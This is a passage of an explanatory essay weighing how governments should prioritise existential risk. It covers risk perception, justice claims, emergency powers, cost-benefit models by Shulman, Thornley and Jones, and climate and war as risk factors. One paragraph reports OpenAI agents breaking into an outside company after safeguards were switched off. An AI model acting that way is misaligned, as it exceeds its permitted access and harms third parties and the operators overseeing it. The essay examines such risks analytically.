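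His remarks fit a long line of research, much of which the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised in "Perception of Risk" (*Science*, 1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate many hazards and found that two sets of qualities accounted for much of the variation in their answers. The first, "dread risk", is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, deadly and capable of killing many people at once. The second, "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, invisible or poorly understood. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths more closely, put it twentieth.

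Misplaced fear can kill people. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people than usual died on American roads in the year after the 11 September 2001 attacks, because travellers afraid to fly drove instead.

AI has nearly all the qualities on Slovic's two lists, so people would probably fear it a lot even if it were fairly safe. Supporters of the one-among-many view conclude that a government should not set its priorities by how strongly the public fears each risk.

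That is good advice, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Hammitt can say that people fear flying too much because he knows how many passengers and drivers die each year. Nobody has figures like that for extinction. The psychology explains why people might feel afraid whether or not they have reason to, so we need other evidence to estimate the size of the risk.

Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain who gives the high estimates. Hubinger and Coxon worked with advanced AI every day. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public gave a lower probability than experts did to an AI disaster far smaller than extinction. If unfamiliarity were driving the estimates, the public should have given the higher figure, although a probability is not a measure of fear.

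Hammitt's observation also implies that people worry too little about dangers they have grown used to. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* makes this point about nuclear weapons. Anyone aged 81 or younger has lived entirely under a threat that most people now take for granted, and the essay argues that war is a better reason for alarm than either AI or climate change. The Lancet commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Correcting for familiarity might therefore make AI a lower priority, but it would make nuclear war, which is also an existential risk, a higher one.

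### What people harmed now can claim

The objection from justice often appears as a complaint about attention. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people have to ignore data centres and AI war machines to accept a choice between AI apocalypse and AI salvation. El Louadi quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who said in November 2025 that AI was "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. El Louadi adds that people may come to accept present harms in order to avoid a future apocalypse. Whether fear of extinction diverts attention is an empirical question, but the moral argument doesn't depend on the answer.

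Policing gives a clearer example than AI. Suppose a police officer shoots and kills an unarmed man who threatened no one. Measured only by deaths, this is a small part of a fairly small problem. Police in the United States kill more than a thousand people a year, not all of them wrongfully, while road accidents kill about 40,000. But when the state wrongfully kills someone, it also violates his rights, and it owes his family an honest investigation, a prosecution if the evidence supports one, and compensation. These obligations arise from what the officer did, so a higher estimate of the risk from engineered viruses does not reduce them.

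In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls held that justice gives each person a protection that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. European human rights law also treats killings by the state as special. After British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, the European Court of Human Rights held in *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995) that states must effectively investigate killings by their agents.

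But people under threat also have claims. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still put others in danger without their consent, and the law punishes him for it. If Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right, AI companies are exposing everyone alive to a far greater danger. The same European court has enforced a duty to prevent deaths. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), it found that Turkey had violated the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed people living nearby. Officials had known about the danger from an expert report and had not acted.

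A claim to protection from existential risk is usually harder to make precise. The Turkish officials had a warning about a particular place, but a rough guess about the next hundred years doesn't tell us who the victims would be, and may not tell us who would be to blame. Nobody creates the danger from an asteroid, so people can ask their government for reasonable protection from it but can't hold anyone responsible for causing it. AI is more like the rubbish tip, because identifiable organisations create the danger and governments can regulate them.

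These claims seldom compete directly. A government should not close its police complaints office to pay for AI research, or ignore a credible threat to everyone's life because it still has shootings to investigate. Victims of police violence therefore have a claim of justice that no estimate of extinction risk can cancel. This does not mean that preventing extinction deserves less money than it gets now, or less than policing gets, once the state has met its obligations to both groups.

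### Exceptional powers and who would hold them

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise how people study existential risk, though they call the study of extinction itself "commendable and overdue". They argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the belief that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the present human form). They suspect that few people accept all three. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from very rich donors.

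The definition of existential risk can include a view of what humanity is for. Under Bostrom's original definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major technological progress. He put that outcome in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would consider such a billion years a rather good future, but someone who considered it a catastrophe might take large risks to prevent it.

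Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that efforts to reduce existential risk will do humanity more harm than good. The world government that MacAskill and Assadi imagined, which would prevent extinction but impose permanent authoritarian rule, is an extreme case. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* explains how careful people might be drawn towards such measures, because almost any harm looks tolerable when weighed against human extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious population figure, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would be worth a million lives, so a policy that achieved this by killing half a million people would count as a net gain. Neither philosopher proposes this, but they need a moral principle outside the calculation to rule it out.

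Fear can have the same effect without any arithmetic. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, then assess the damage after the fear has faded.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging how extraordinary a measure is by whether it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, whether it restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, and whether it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these conditions a measure meets, the stronger its justification should be. A temporary ban on improving AI models, which Coxon suggested, would meet the first. It would also meet the second if the fear is that criminals will misuse the models, but arguably not if the fear is that a company will lose control of its own system. It would meet the third if a president declared it instead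 of a legislature passing it. A company's decision to invite outside evaluators into its offices meets none of the three.

As a warning, Narayanan and Kapoor recall the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software because it thought encryption would help criminals. The government controlled exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Not all the history favours government restraint, however. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that Americans accepted a larger surveillance apparatus after terrorists began using dynamite.

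The main reply is that doing nothing also carries a risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* observes that AI is developing quickly and that policymakers will have to decide under uncertainty. A fair comparison would weigh the harm a measure might do against the harm that might follow without it. Inaction also leaves power in a few hands. If governments leave AI alone, unelected executives at a few companies will decide how much danger everyone else must accept.

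Cremer and Kemp propose bringing more people and more methods into the decisions, which would make abuse less likely. But citizens who had heard the evidence might still vote for a strict ban on dangerous research, or for a large separate budget to prevent pandemics. Democratic control limits who may exercise exceptional powers, and perhaps for how long, but it doesn't require the public to rank extinction alongside its other problems.

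### Philip Ball's essays

After Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball brought several of these arguments to a wider public. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published that September, Ball (2026) wrote that laws are urgently needed to deal with fraud, deepfakes, copyright breaches and AI-generated child pornography. He followed it in October with *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, in which he blamed the industry for imposing the story of extinction on everybody else.

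Three of Ball's points are arguments that readers can test. He complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at 10%, a number he thinks had no basis. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism more carefully. The criticism is a good reason to distrust the number, but rejecting it leaves us with no estimate rather than an estimate near zero. Ball's demand for laws against present harms is also sound, though a parliament could pass them and still regulate the most powerful systems.

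Ball's best argument is about responsibility. When OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company, journalists wrote that the AI had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have shut it down if they had been paying attention. This argument rightly puts the blame on the company. It is less reassuring about the danger, because a company that fails to watch a weaker system may also fail to watch a stronger one.

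His other claims are about motives. He suggests that alarm may help sell the technology, because anything that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot judge. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger were both sincere. In the October essay he says the real answer to such warnings lies in how the industry has framed the debate rather than in the probabilities.

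Most people cannot examine an unreleased AI model, so they have good reason to ask what its makers gain by calling it dangerous. But a seller's warning may be true, and Ball's history includes people with nothing to sell. Bostrom was a philosopher when he published his book on superintelligence in 2014, and Stephen Hawking was a physicist. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. AI companies also gain from persuading customers and regulators that their products are safe.

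## The case for one budget and one measure

Supporters of the common-measure view think governments can already use cost-benefit analysis to work out how much to spend on preventing extinction. A finance ministry can't get that figure from an estimate of a hundred trillion future lives or from a suspicion of AI companies. Cost-benefit analysis compares what a policy costs with the monetary value of its effects. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required American agencies to carry it out for every major regulation. Supporters say that if governments also used it on the largest dangers, existential risk would get a large budget without being treated as a special case.

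Shulman and Thornley give the fullest version of this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter that the Global Priorities Institute issued as a working paper in 2024. They claim that governments should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter, because such a catastrophe could kill billions of people alive now.

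### How to price a small cut in everyone's risk

The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, the amount per death avoided that governments use to value small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate the figure from surveys or from people's behavior, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs and how much they spend on smoke alarms.

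The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, values a statistical life at $14.2 million. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise.

To value a policy that makes everyone slightly safer, an analyst multiplies three numbers:

benefit = number of people × value of a statistical life × reduction in each person's probability of death

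In a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, a policy that cuts each person's chance of death by 0.1 percentage points avoids 340,000 deaths on average. If each avoided death is valued at $13 million, the policy is worth about $4.4 trillion. At the current value of $14.2 million, it is worth $4.8 trillion, roughly 15% of what the United States produces in a year.

The formula puts all risks on one scale because it doesn't depend on the cause of death. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk from cancer is worth as much as the same cut in the risk from AI. The formula also excludes foreigners and people not yet born. A country of 5 million would value the same cut at only $71 billion, so it would turn down many projects that a large country, or a group of small ones sharing the cost, should accept.

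### What Shulman and Thornley would buy

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risks for the next hundred years from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. (Ord's lower figure of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war covers only wars from which humanity would never recover.) Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if spread evenly. A catastrophe by their definition might kill only 5 billion of 9 billion people, so they multiply by 5/9. They conclude that an American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

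Ord's 10% figure for AI doesn't fit neatly into a count of deaths, because it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines.

They propose a ten-year American programme costing less than $400 billion. It would pay for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network that searches wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. It would also fund AI safety research and arms control, including work to take American missiles off hair-trigger alert. The costs they list come to about $320 billion. About $300 billion of this goes to pandemics and about $10 billion each to nuclear war and AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk they assume.

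Shulman and Thornley assume that the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. After the 5/9 adjustment, that reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, which gives $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year for ten years, as if the government paid all the costs on the first day and got all the benefits on the last. That leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and that share alone, $517 billion, would justify the programme.

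They regard those assumptions as deliberately harsh. Their best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also value a life at $11.8 million and use a discount rate of 3%, the ratio rises above 20.

### Why voters might accept it

The longtermist argument would justify much larger sacrifices than cost-benefit analysis does. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government which took the argument literally might build underground colonies whose residents never left, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for them. Voters would vote that government out. A government that follows cost-benefit analysis starts from what its citizens would pay for their own safety, so it seldom asks them for much more than is in their interest.

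They argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for this, because the measures that do most for humanity's survival also save present lives cheaply. Further measures also achieve less once the best ones are in place. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than a thousand people, and a further 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure on its own removes half a percentage point, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. They judge, without calculating the difference, that an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strongly longtermist one.

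The two policies differ most over refuges, well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would save few people now alive, so the ordinary calculation would give them almost no money. Shulman and Thornley would pay for them out of what citizens are willing to give for moral reasons. If each American would contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, and one survey suggests they might succeed. The share of respondents who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. But Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to not lobbying for more than the public is willing to pay.

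Public acceptance may not be enough, because governments can abandon the method. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the deaths its new clean-air rules prevent by limiting fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier valuations were too uncertain. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency will still count the reductions in emissions while it considers other techniques. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method more than forty years ago, as saying the change would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations". If the agency finds deaths from air pollution too uncertain to value after decades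 of medical research, it is unlikely to put a money value on deaths from a virus that nobody has yet made.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks the same question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

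In Jones's model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI may kill everyone. Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Jones values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. He finds that a society should spend 15.8% of its income on AI safety every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If he halves the initial risk, the best share falls to 8.3%. If he instead adds concern for one future generation the size of the present one, it rises to 29.5%.

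The result is most sensitive to low risk combined with ineffective spending. With an initial risk of 0.1%, or with spending only a fifth as effective, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of national income. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third. He told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American output is more than $310 billion a year.

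These percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. He estimates that removing a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 to each person. Output per person is about $85,000 a year, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. That spending would remove only a third of the risk. The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version, where Jones measures spending against ten years' income but values a life in single years of consumption. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is probably too high as well.

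By the simple formula, and with Jones's other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending 1% of national income a year would cost each person $8,500 over the decade and buy safety worth about $3,350. It would pay for itself only if the initial risk were above about 2.5%. The median answers in both AI Impacts surveys are higher, although those questions had no ten-year limit and weren't about extinction alone. Jones may therefore be right that the world spends far too little, but only if the risk is greater than the 1% he starts from or the spending is more effective than he assumes.

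The same method can also favor taking the risk, because it weighs AI's benefits and dangers on a single scale. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) asks what chance of extinction people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. They should accept a 33% chance if extra income stays fairly valuable to them as they get richer, but 2% or less if its value falls off faster. If AI would also halve death rates, even the second, more cautious group should accept about 25%, for much the same reason that Bostrom's patient accepts surgery.

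### Guesses about the danger and the remedy

Anyone can look up a country's population and its official value of a life, but the reduction in risk is a guess, and the answer is proportional to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) objects that cost-benefit analysis turns such guesses into drastic policy. An official who accepts even a 1% chance of billions of deaths will conclude that the government should multiply its spending and consider stopping AI development.

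They point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. We couldn't tell whom to trust from their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good except that he never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

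This matters a great deal for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which they assume would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the 1.85% risk they start from for the decade. If the true risk were a tenth as large and the programme still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit would fall from $646 billion to $65 billion, far below the cost. The effect of the spending is just as uncertain. They defend the 0.1-point figure by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This explains what the guess means but adds no evidence for it. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the risk by less than a twentieth as much as Shulman and Thornley assume.

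Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate so long as they exceed some low value. Even on their harsh assumptions, the programme's benefits equal its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 1,600.

They have a better reply for pandemics, which take most of the money. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than this part of the programme costs. The world has had about one such pandemic a century, or a 1% chance each year, so the programme would have to prevent a fifth of them. Judging whether that is realistic doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event.

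AI has no such record, but it accounts for only about $10 billion of the programme. On the harsh assumptions, that money pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing billions of people this decade would need to believe the research removes about 1.5% of that danger, which many sceptics could accept. Spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI safety, as Jones suggests, would require much more confidence in both numbers.

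### From small personal risks to everyone's death

Economists measured the value of a statistical life for small risks to individuals. A typical policy changes a person's chance of dying in a given year by about 1 in 10,000, according to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. At the official American value, people would pay $1,420 each to remove a risk of that size. If the payment rose in proportion to the risk, they would each pay $142,000 to remove a 1% risk, more than most of them earn in a year, and $14.2 million to avoid certain death, a sum hardly any of them have.

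Economists faced this problem during Covid. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* warns that analysts can't apply the usual value without adjustment when a person's risk changes by about 1% in a year. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) calculated that a society should be willing to give up 41% of a year's consumption to avoid a disease that kills 0.81% of people, and 28% to avoid one that kills 0.44%. The first death rate is about 84% higher than the second, but the acceptable loss of consumption is only about 46% higher.

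Shulman and Thornley can answer that their programme changes individual risks very little. It lowers each American's chance of death by 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is smaller than the changes agencies routinely price. Jones considers much larger spending, so he has to allow for each further sacrifice hurting more than the last. A shortcut that ignores both this and the falling returns to safety spending gives a figure of 40% of national income, compared with 15.8% in his full model. A government also cannot simply add up separate analyses of several catastrophes, as the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck have shown.

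The measure may also undervalue preventing extinction. A worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job expects his children and his country to outlive him. Economists can't infer from his wages what he would pay to prevent everyone from dying together. The formula counts extinction as some 8 billion separate deaths, so killing everyone is only about 1% worse than killing 99% of people, which is the judgement Parfit rejected. Shulman and Thornley would add whatever citizens would pay to protect humanity's future, as they do with refuges. This gives Parfit's concern weight only to the extent that the public shares it.

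### Deaths and rights

The official value already contains moral choices. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, and Viscusi told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for doing so. An economist can report what parents would pay to protect their children, but that doesn't settle whether the state should give a child's life more weight.

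A measure of deaths avoided also leaves out how people die. An unlawful killing by a police officer counts the same as a fatal fall from a ladder, regardless of what the state owes the victim's family.

Shulman and Thornley don't address this objection directly, but their method of counting moral commitments can be used to answer it. The US Justice Department has estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape, and used the estimate to justify a regulation against rape in prisons. It also considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do, and noted that a few pennies each would be enough. Officials could price the public's concern about police killings in the same way.

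This makes the protection of one person depend on the generosity of others. A prisoner has a right not to be raped even if other citizens would pay nothing to prevent it. A government can avoid the problem by meeting its obligations first and using cost-benefit analysis to divide the rest of its budget. Shulman and Thornley's programme would easily fit this approach, since vaccines and wastewater monitoring violate nobody's rights.

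Bans are harder to justify by comparing benefits and costs than research funding is. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count estimates of AI extinction risk among those beliefs. A taxpayer who thinks the estimates are nonsense loses only a few dollars to a research programme, but a company barred from releasing its model loses much more, so officials owe it a better reason than a favourable ratio of benefits to costs.

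## Whether catastrophic risk can be separated from climate change, war and policing

Ord gives each danger its own probability, and Shulman and Thornley's programme gives each its own share of the money. Treating the dangers separately works well if they are mostly independent. But a run of failed monsoons could push two nuclear-armed neighbours towards war, and a war could stop governments from agreeing on rules for laboratories or AI. If such links are strong, anyone who ranks climate change low because heat alone won't kill everybody may be leaving out most of the danger it creates.

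A risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. People who see existential risk as one worry among many can use this idea to argue that extinction isn't a separate problem, since dealing with war, hunger and climate change may be the way to prevent it. People who see existential risk as a separate priority can accept these links and still ask how strong they are.

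### Could warming end humanity directly?

Ord and MacAskill both doubt that warming alone could cause human extinction. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, quotes Ord as finding it "difficult to see" how even 13°C of warming could do so directly. People could still grow crops in some regions and survive without air conditioning in some places. MacAskill thought that rich countries could adapt to 7–10°C of warming and that temperate regions would escape "relatively unscathed".

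Those temperatures are far above what scientists expect this century. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the world was then on course for between 2.1°C and 3.9°C of warming by 2100. The climate may be more sensitive than expected, and the paper gives an 18% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. It also cites simulations in which very high concentrations of carbon dioxide break up banks of low cloud that cool the Earth, adding about 8°C of warming, though it calls effects of this kind largely speculative.

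McLaughlin thinks Ord and MacAskill are too confident, because few researchers have studied such high temperatures and several climate scientists consider MacAskill's claims seriously misguided. But a scientist can reject the idea that temperate countries would suffer relatively little and still expect some people to survive. McLaughlin doesn't assume that extinction is likely either.

### The indirect route

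Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and his co-authors worry more about what warming would do to societies. It could cause food shortages, loss of land and economic damage in many countries at once, and it could help start wars and spread disease. It could also leave humanity too weak to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. They call this last possibility a latent risk, one that lies dormant until something else goes wrong.

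*Extinction of the human species* cites a geological precedent, the asteroid that struck at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, when huge volcanic eruptions had already put life under stress. The modern food system is also vulnerable. About two-thirds of countries import more food than they export, according to *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, so a shock that interrupts trade could cause hunger far from where it began.

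Kemp and his co-authors also estimate that, with high emissions and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070. About 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Many of the places that would become this hot are in states that are already politically fragile.

Beard and Kemp (2024) conclude in *Existential Change* that the question should be how much warming adds to the total risk in a particular kind of world, not whether climate change is an existential risk. In their view, 3°C of warming could be manageable in a world with international cooperation, trusted institutions and the technology to adapt, but catastrophic in one full of conflict and inequality.

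Beard and Kemp also argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, mention warming of 3°C or more less often than its likelihood justifies. They give several reasons for this neglect. The Paris Agreement of 2015 drew attention to its targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, and hotter worlds are harder to study. Scientists who have faced years of attacks from the fossil-fuel industry prefer to make cautious claims. Many people also fear that talk of catastrophe will make the public give up.

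Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that the worst cases already get plenty of attention. The most extreme emissions scenarios, which many experts now consider implausible, make up about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on the effects of warming. The scenario behind the 2 billion figure assumes that the world of 2100 still relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. A more plausible high scenario leads to 2.1–3.5°C of warming and costs 2% to 15% of world output in 2100. Burgess and his co-authors expect most countries to be much richer by then, even on pessimistic assumptions about growth. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, maintained that catastrophic climate risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

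The two sides are partly studying different things. A researcher can use an extreme scenario to project wheat yields without asking what happens to a government when the wheat fails. The criticism weakens the figure of 2 billion, but it doesn't show that anyone has properly examined the path from heat to war. The estimates of lost output don't settle the matter either, because those based on the effects of past temperatures use data that include no nuclear war. *Climate Endgame*, however, proposes a programme of research and doesn't show that the path to catastrophe is likely.

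### Multiplying out a chain

Sceptics can object that almost any problem could lead to catastrophe. A trade dispute could cause a recession, which could bring a nationalist government to power, which could start a war. Someone could tell a similar story about bad schools or falling birth rates. If a story were enough, almost every problem would be an existential risk, and the term would not help anyone choose between them. People who believe such a story should therefore estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities.

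The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Step | Chance, if the previous step happens | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Several years of failed harvests in one region this century | 30% | 30% |
| War between two nuclear-armed neighbours there | 10% | 3% |
| Use of nuclear weapons in that war | 10% | 0.3% |
| Worldwide famine that kills billions | 20% | 0.06% |
| Humanity never recovers | 2% | 0.0012% |

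The whole chain has a probability of 12 in a million. Some of that risk would exist without climate change, because harvests have always failed at times. If the first step had a 10% chance without further warming, the chain would have a probability of 4 in a million. Warming would then account for the other 8 in a million, or 1 in 125,000.

If the chain stops at the famine, warming adds 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500, to the risk of a global catastrophe. In this example, climate change is 50 times more likely to cause a global catastrophe than an existential one, because humanity would probably recover even from a famine on that scale. A person who cares mainly about billions of deaths should worry about this chain much more than a person who cares only about extinction.

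Multiplying probabilities is useful because detailed stories sound more likely than they are. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters. They asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second can't be more likely than the first, yet the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely.

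But multiplying can also make a danger look too small. The table covers only one region and one kind of war, while warming could lead to disaster in many other ways. Climate change might also make the later steps more likely, for example by running down the grain stores that survivors would need. Small errors also compound. If every step were twice as likely as in the table, the whole chain would be 32 times as likely, or about 1 in 2,600.

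Even such a rough calculation can help rank the risks. Ten separate chains, each adding 1 in 125,000, would together add about 1 in 12,500. That is less than the 1 in 1,000 Ord gave climate change and far less than the 1 in 10 he gave AI. For climate change to overtake AI on his list, the illustrative guesses would together have to be more than a thousand times too low. The ranking would be much less secure for somebody who thinks the risk from AI is tiny.

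### War between great powers

War can lead to catastrophe much more directly, since a war between nuclear-armed great powers could become a catastrophe almost at once. Fear of such a war also leads governments to develop weapons they otherwise wouldn't. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified building the atomic bomb by the danger that Nazi Germany might get it first, and they carried on after Germany's defeat. Similarly, a government that feared losing a war could rush an AI system into use, or start work on a germ it would never have worked on in peacetime.

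In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that the possibility of great-power war adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next hundred years. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war itself, because he also counted the effect of war, and of preparing for it, on other dangers. For example, part of the 10% risk he assigns to AI would disappear if the great powers knew they would never fight. Adding great-power war to his list as a separate risk would therefore count some of the same risk twice.

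War also makes it harder to reach agreements on other problems. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the example of the Cold War, at the peak of which 70,000 nuclear warheads were ready for use. Both superpowers understood the danger and could have saved more than $10 trillion by getting rid of most of the weapons, but after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

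A dispute between countries can disrupt climate cooperation without any fighting. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China responded by suspending its climate talks with the United States. The talks had nothing to do with Taiwan, but China could use them as leverage.

Still, rivals can sometimes cooperate. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and in 1972 they signed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly broke the treaty on an enormous scale. Hostility between great powers therefore makes agreements harder to reach and much harder to trust.

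The link between war and existential risk favours treating existential risk as one problem among many when it comes to institutions. Foreign ministries and armed forces already work on preventing war, and a new agency for existential risk would have little power over either. But the link also gives foreign ministries a reason to prioritise peace between the great powers, even over ending smaller wars that are killing people now.

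### Policing a vulnerable world

Most of Bostrom's paper is about inventions that could make mass destruction easy. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out grey rather than black because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

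According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and countries can't reliably solve their most serious shared problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. That would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

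He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

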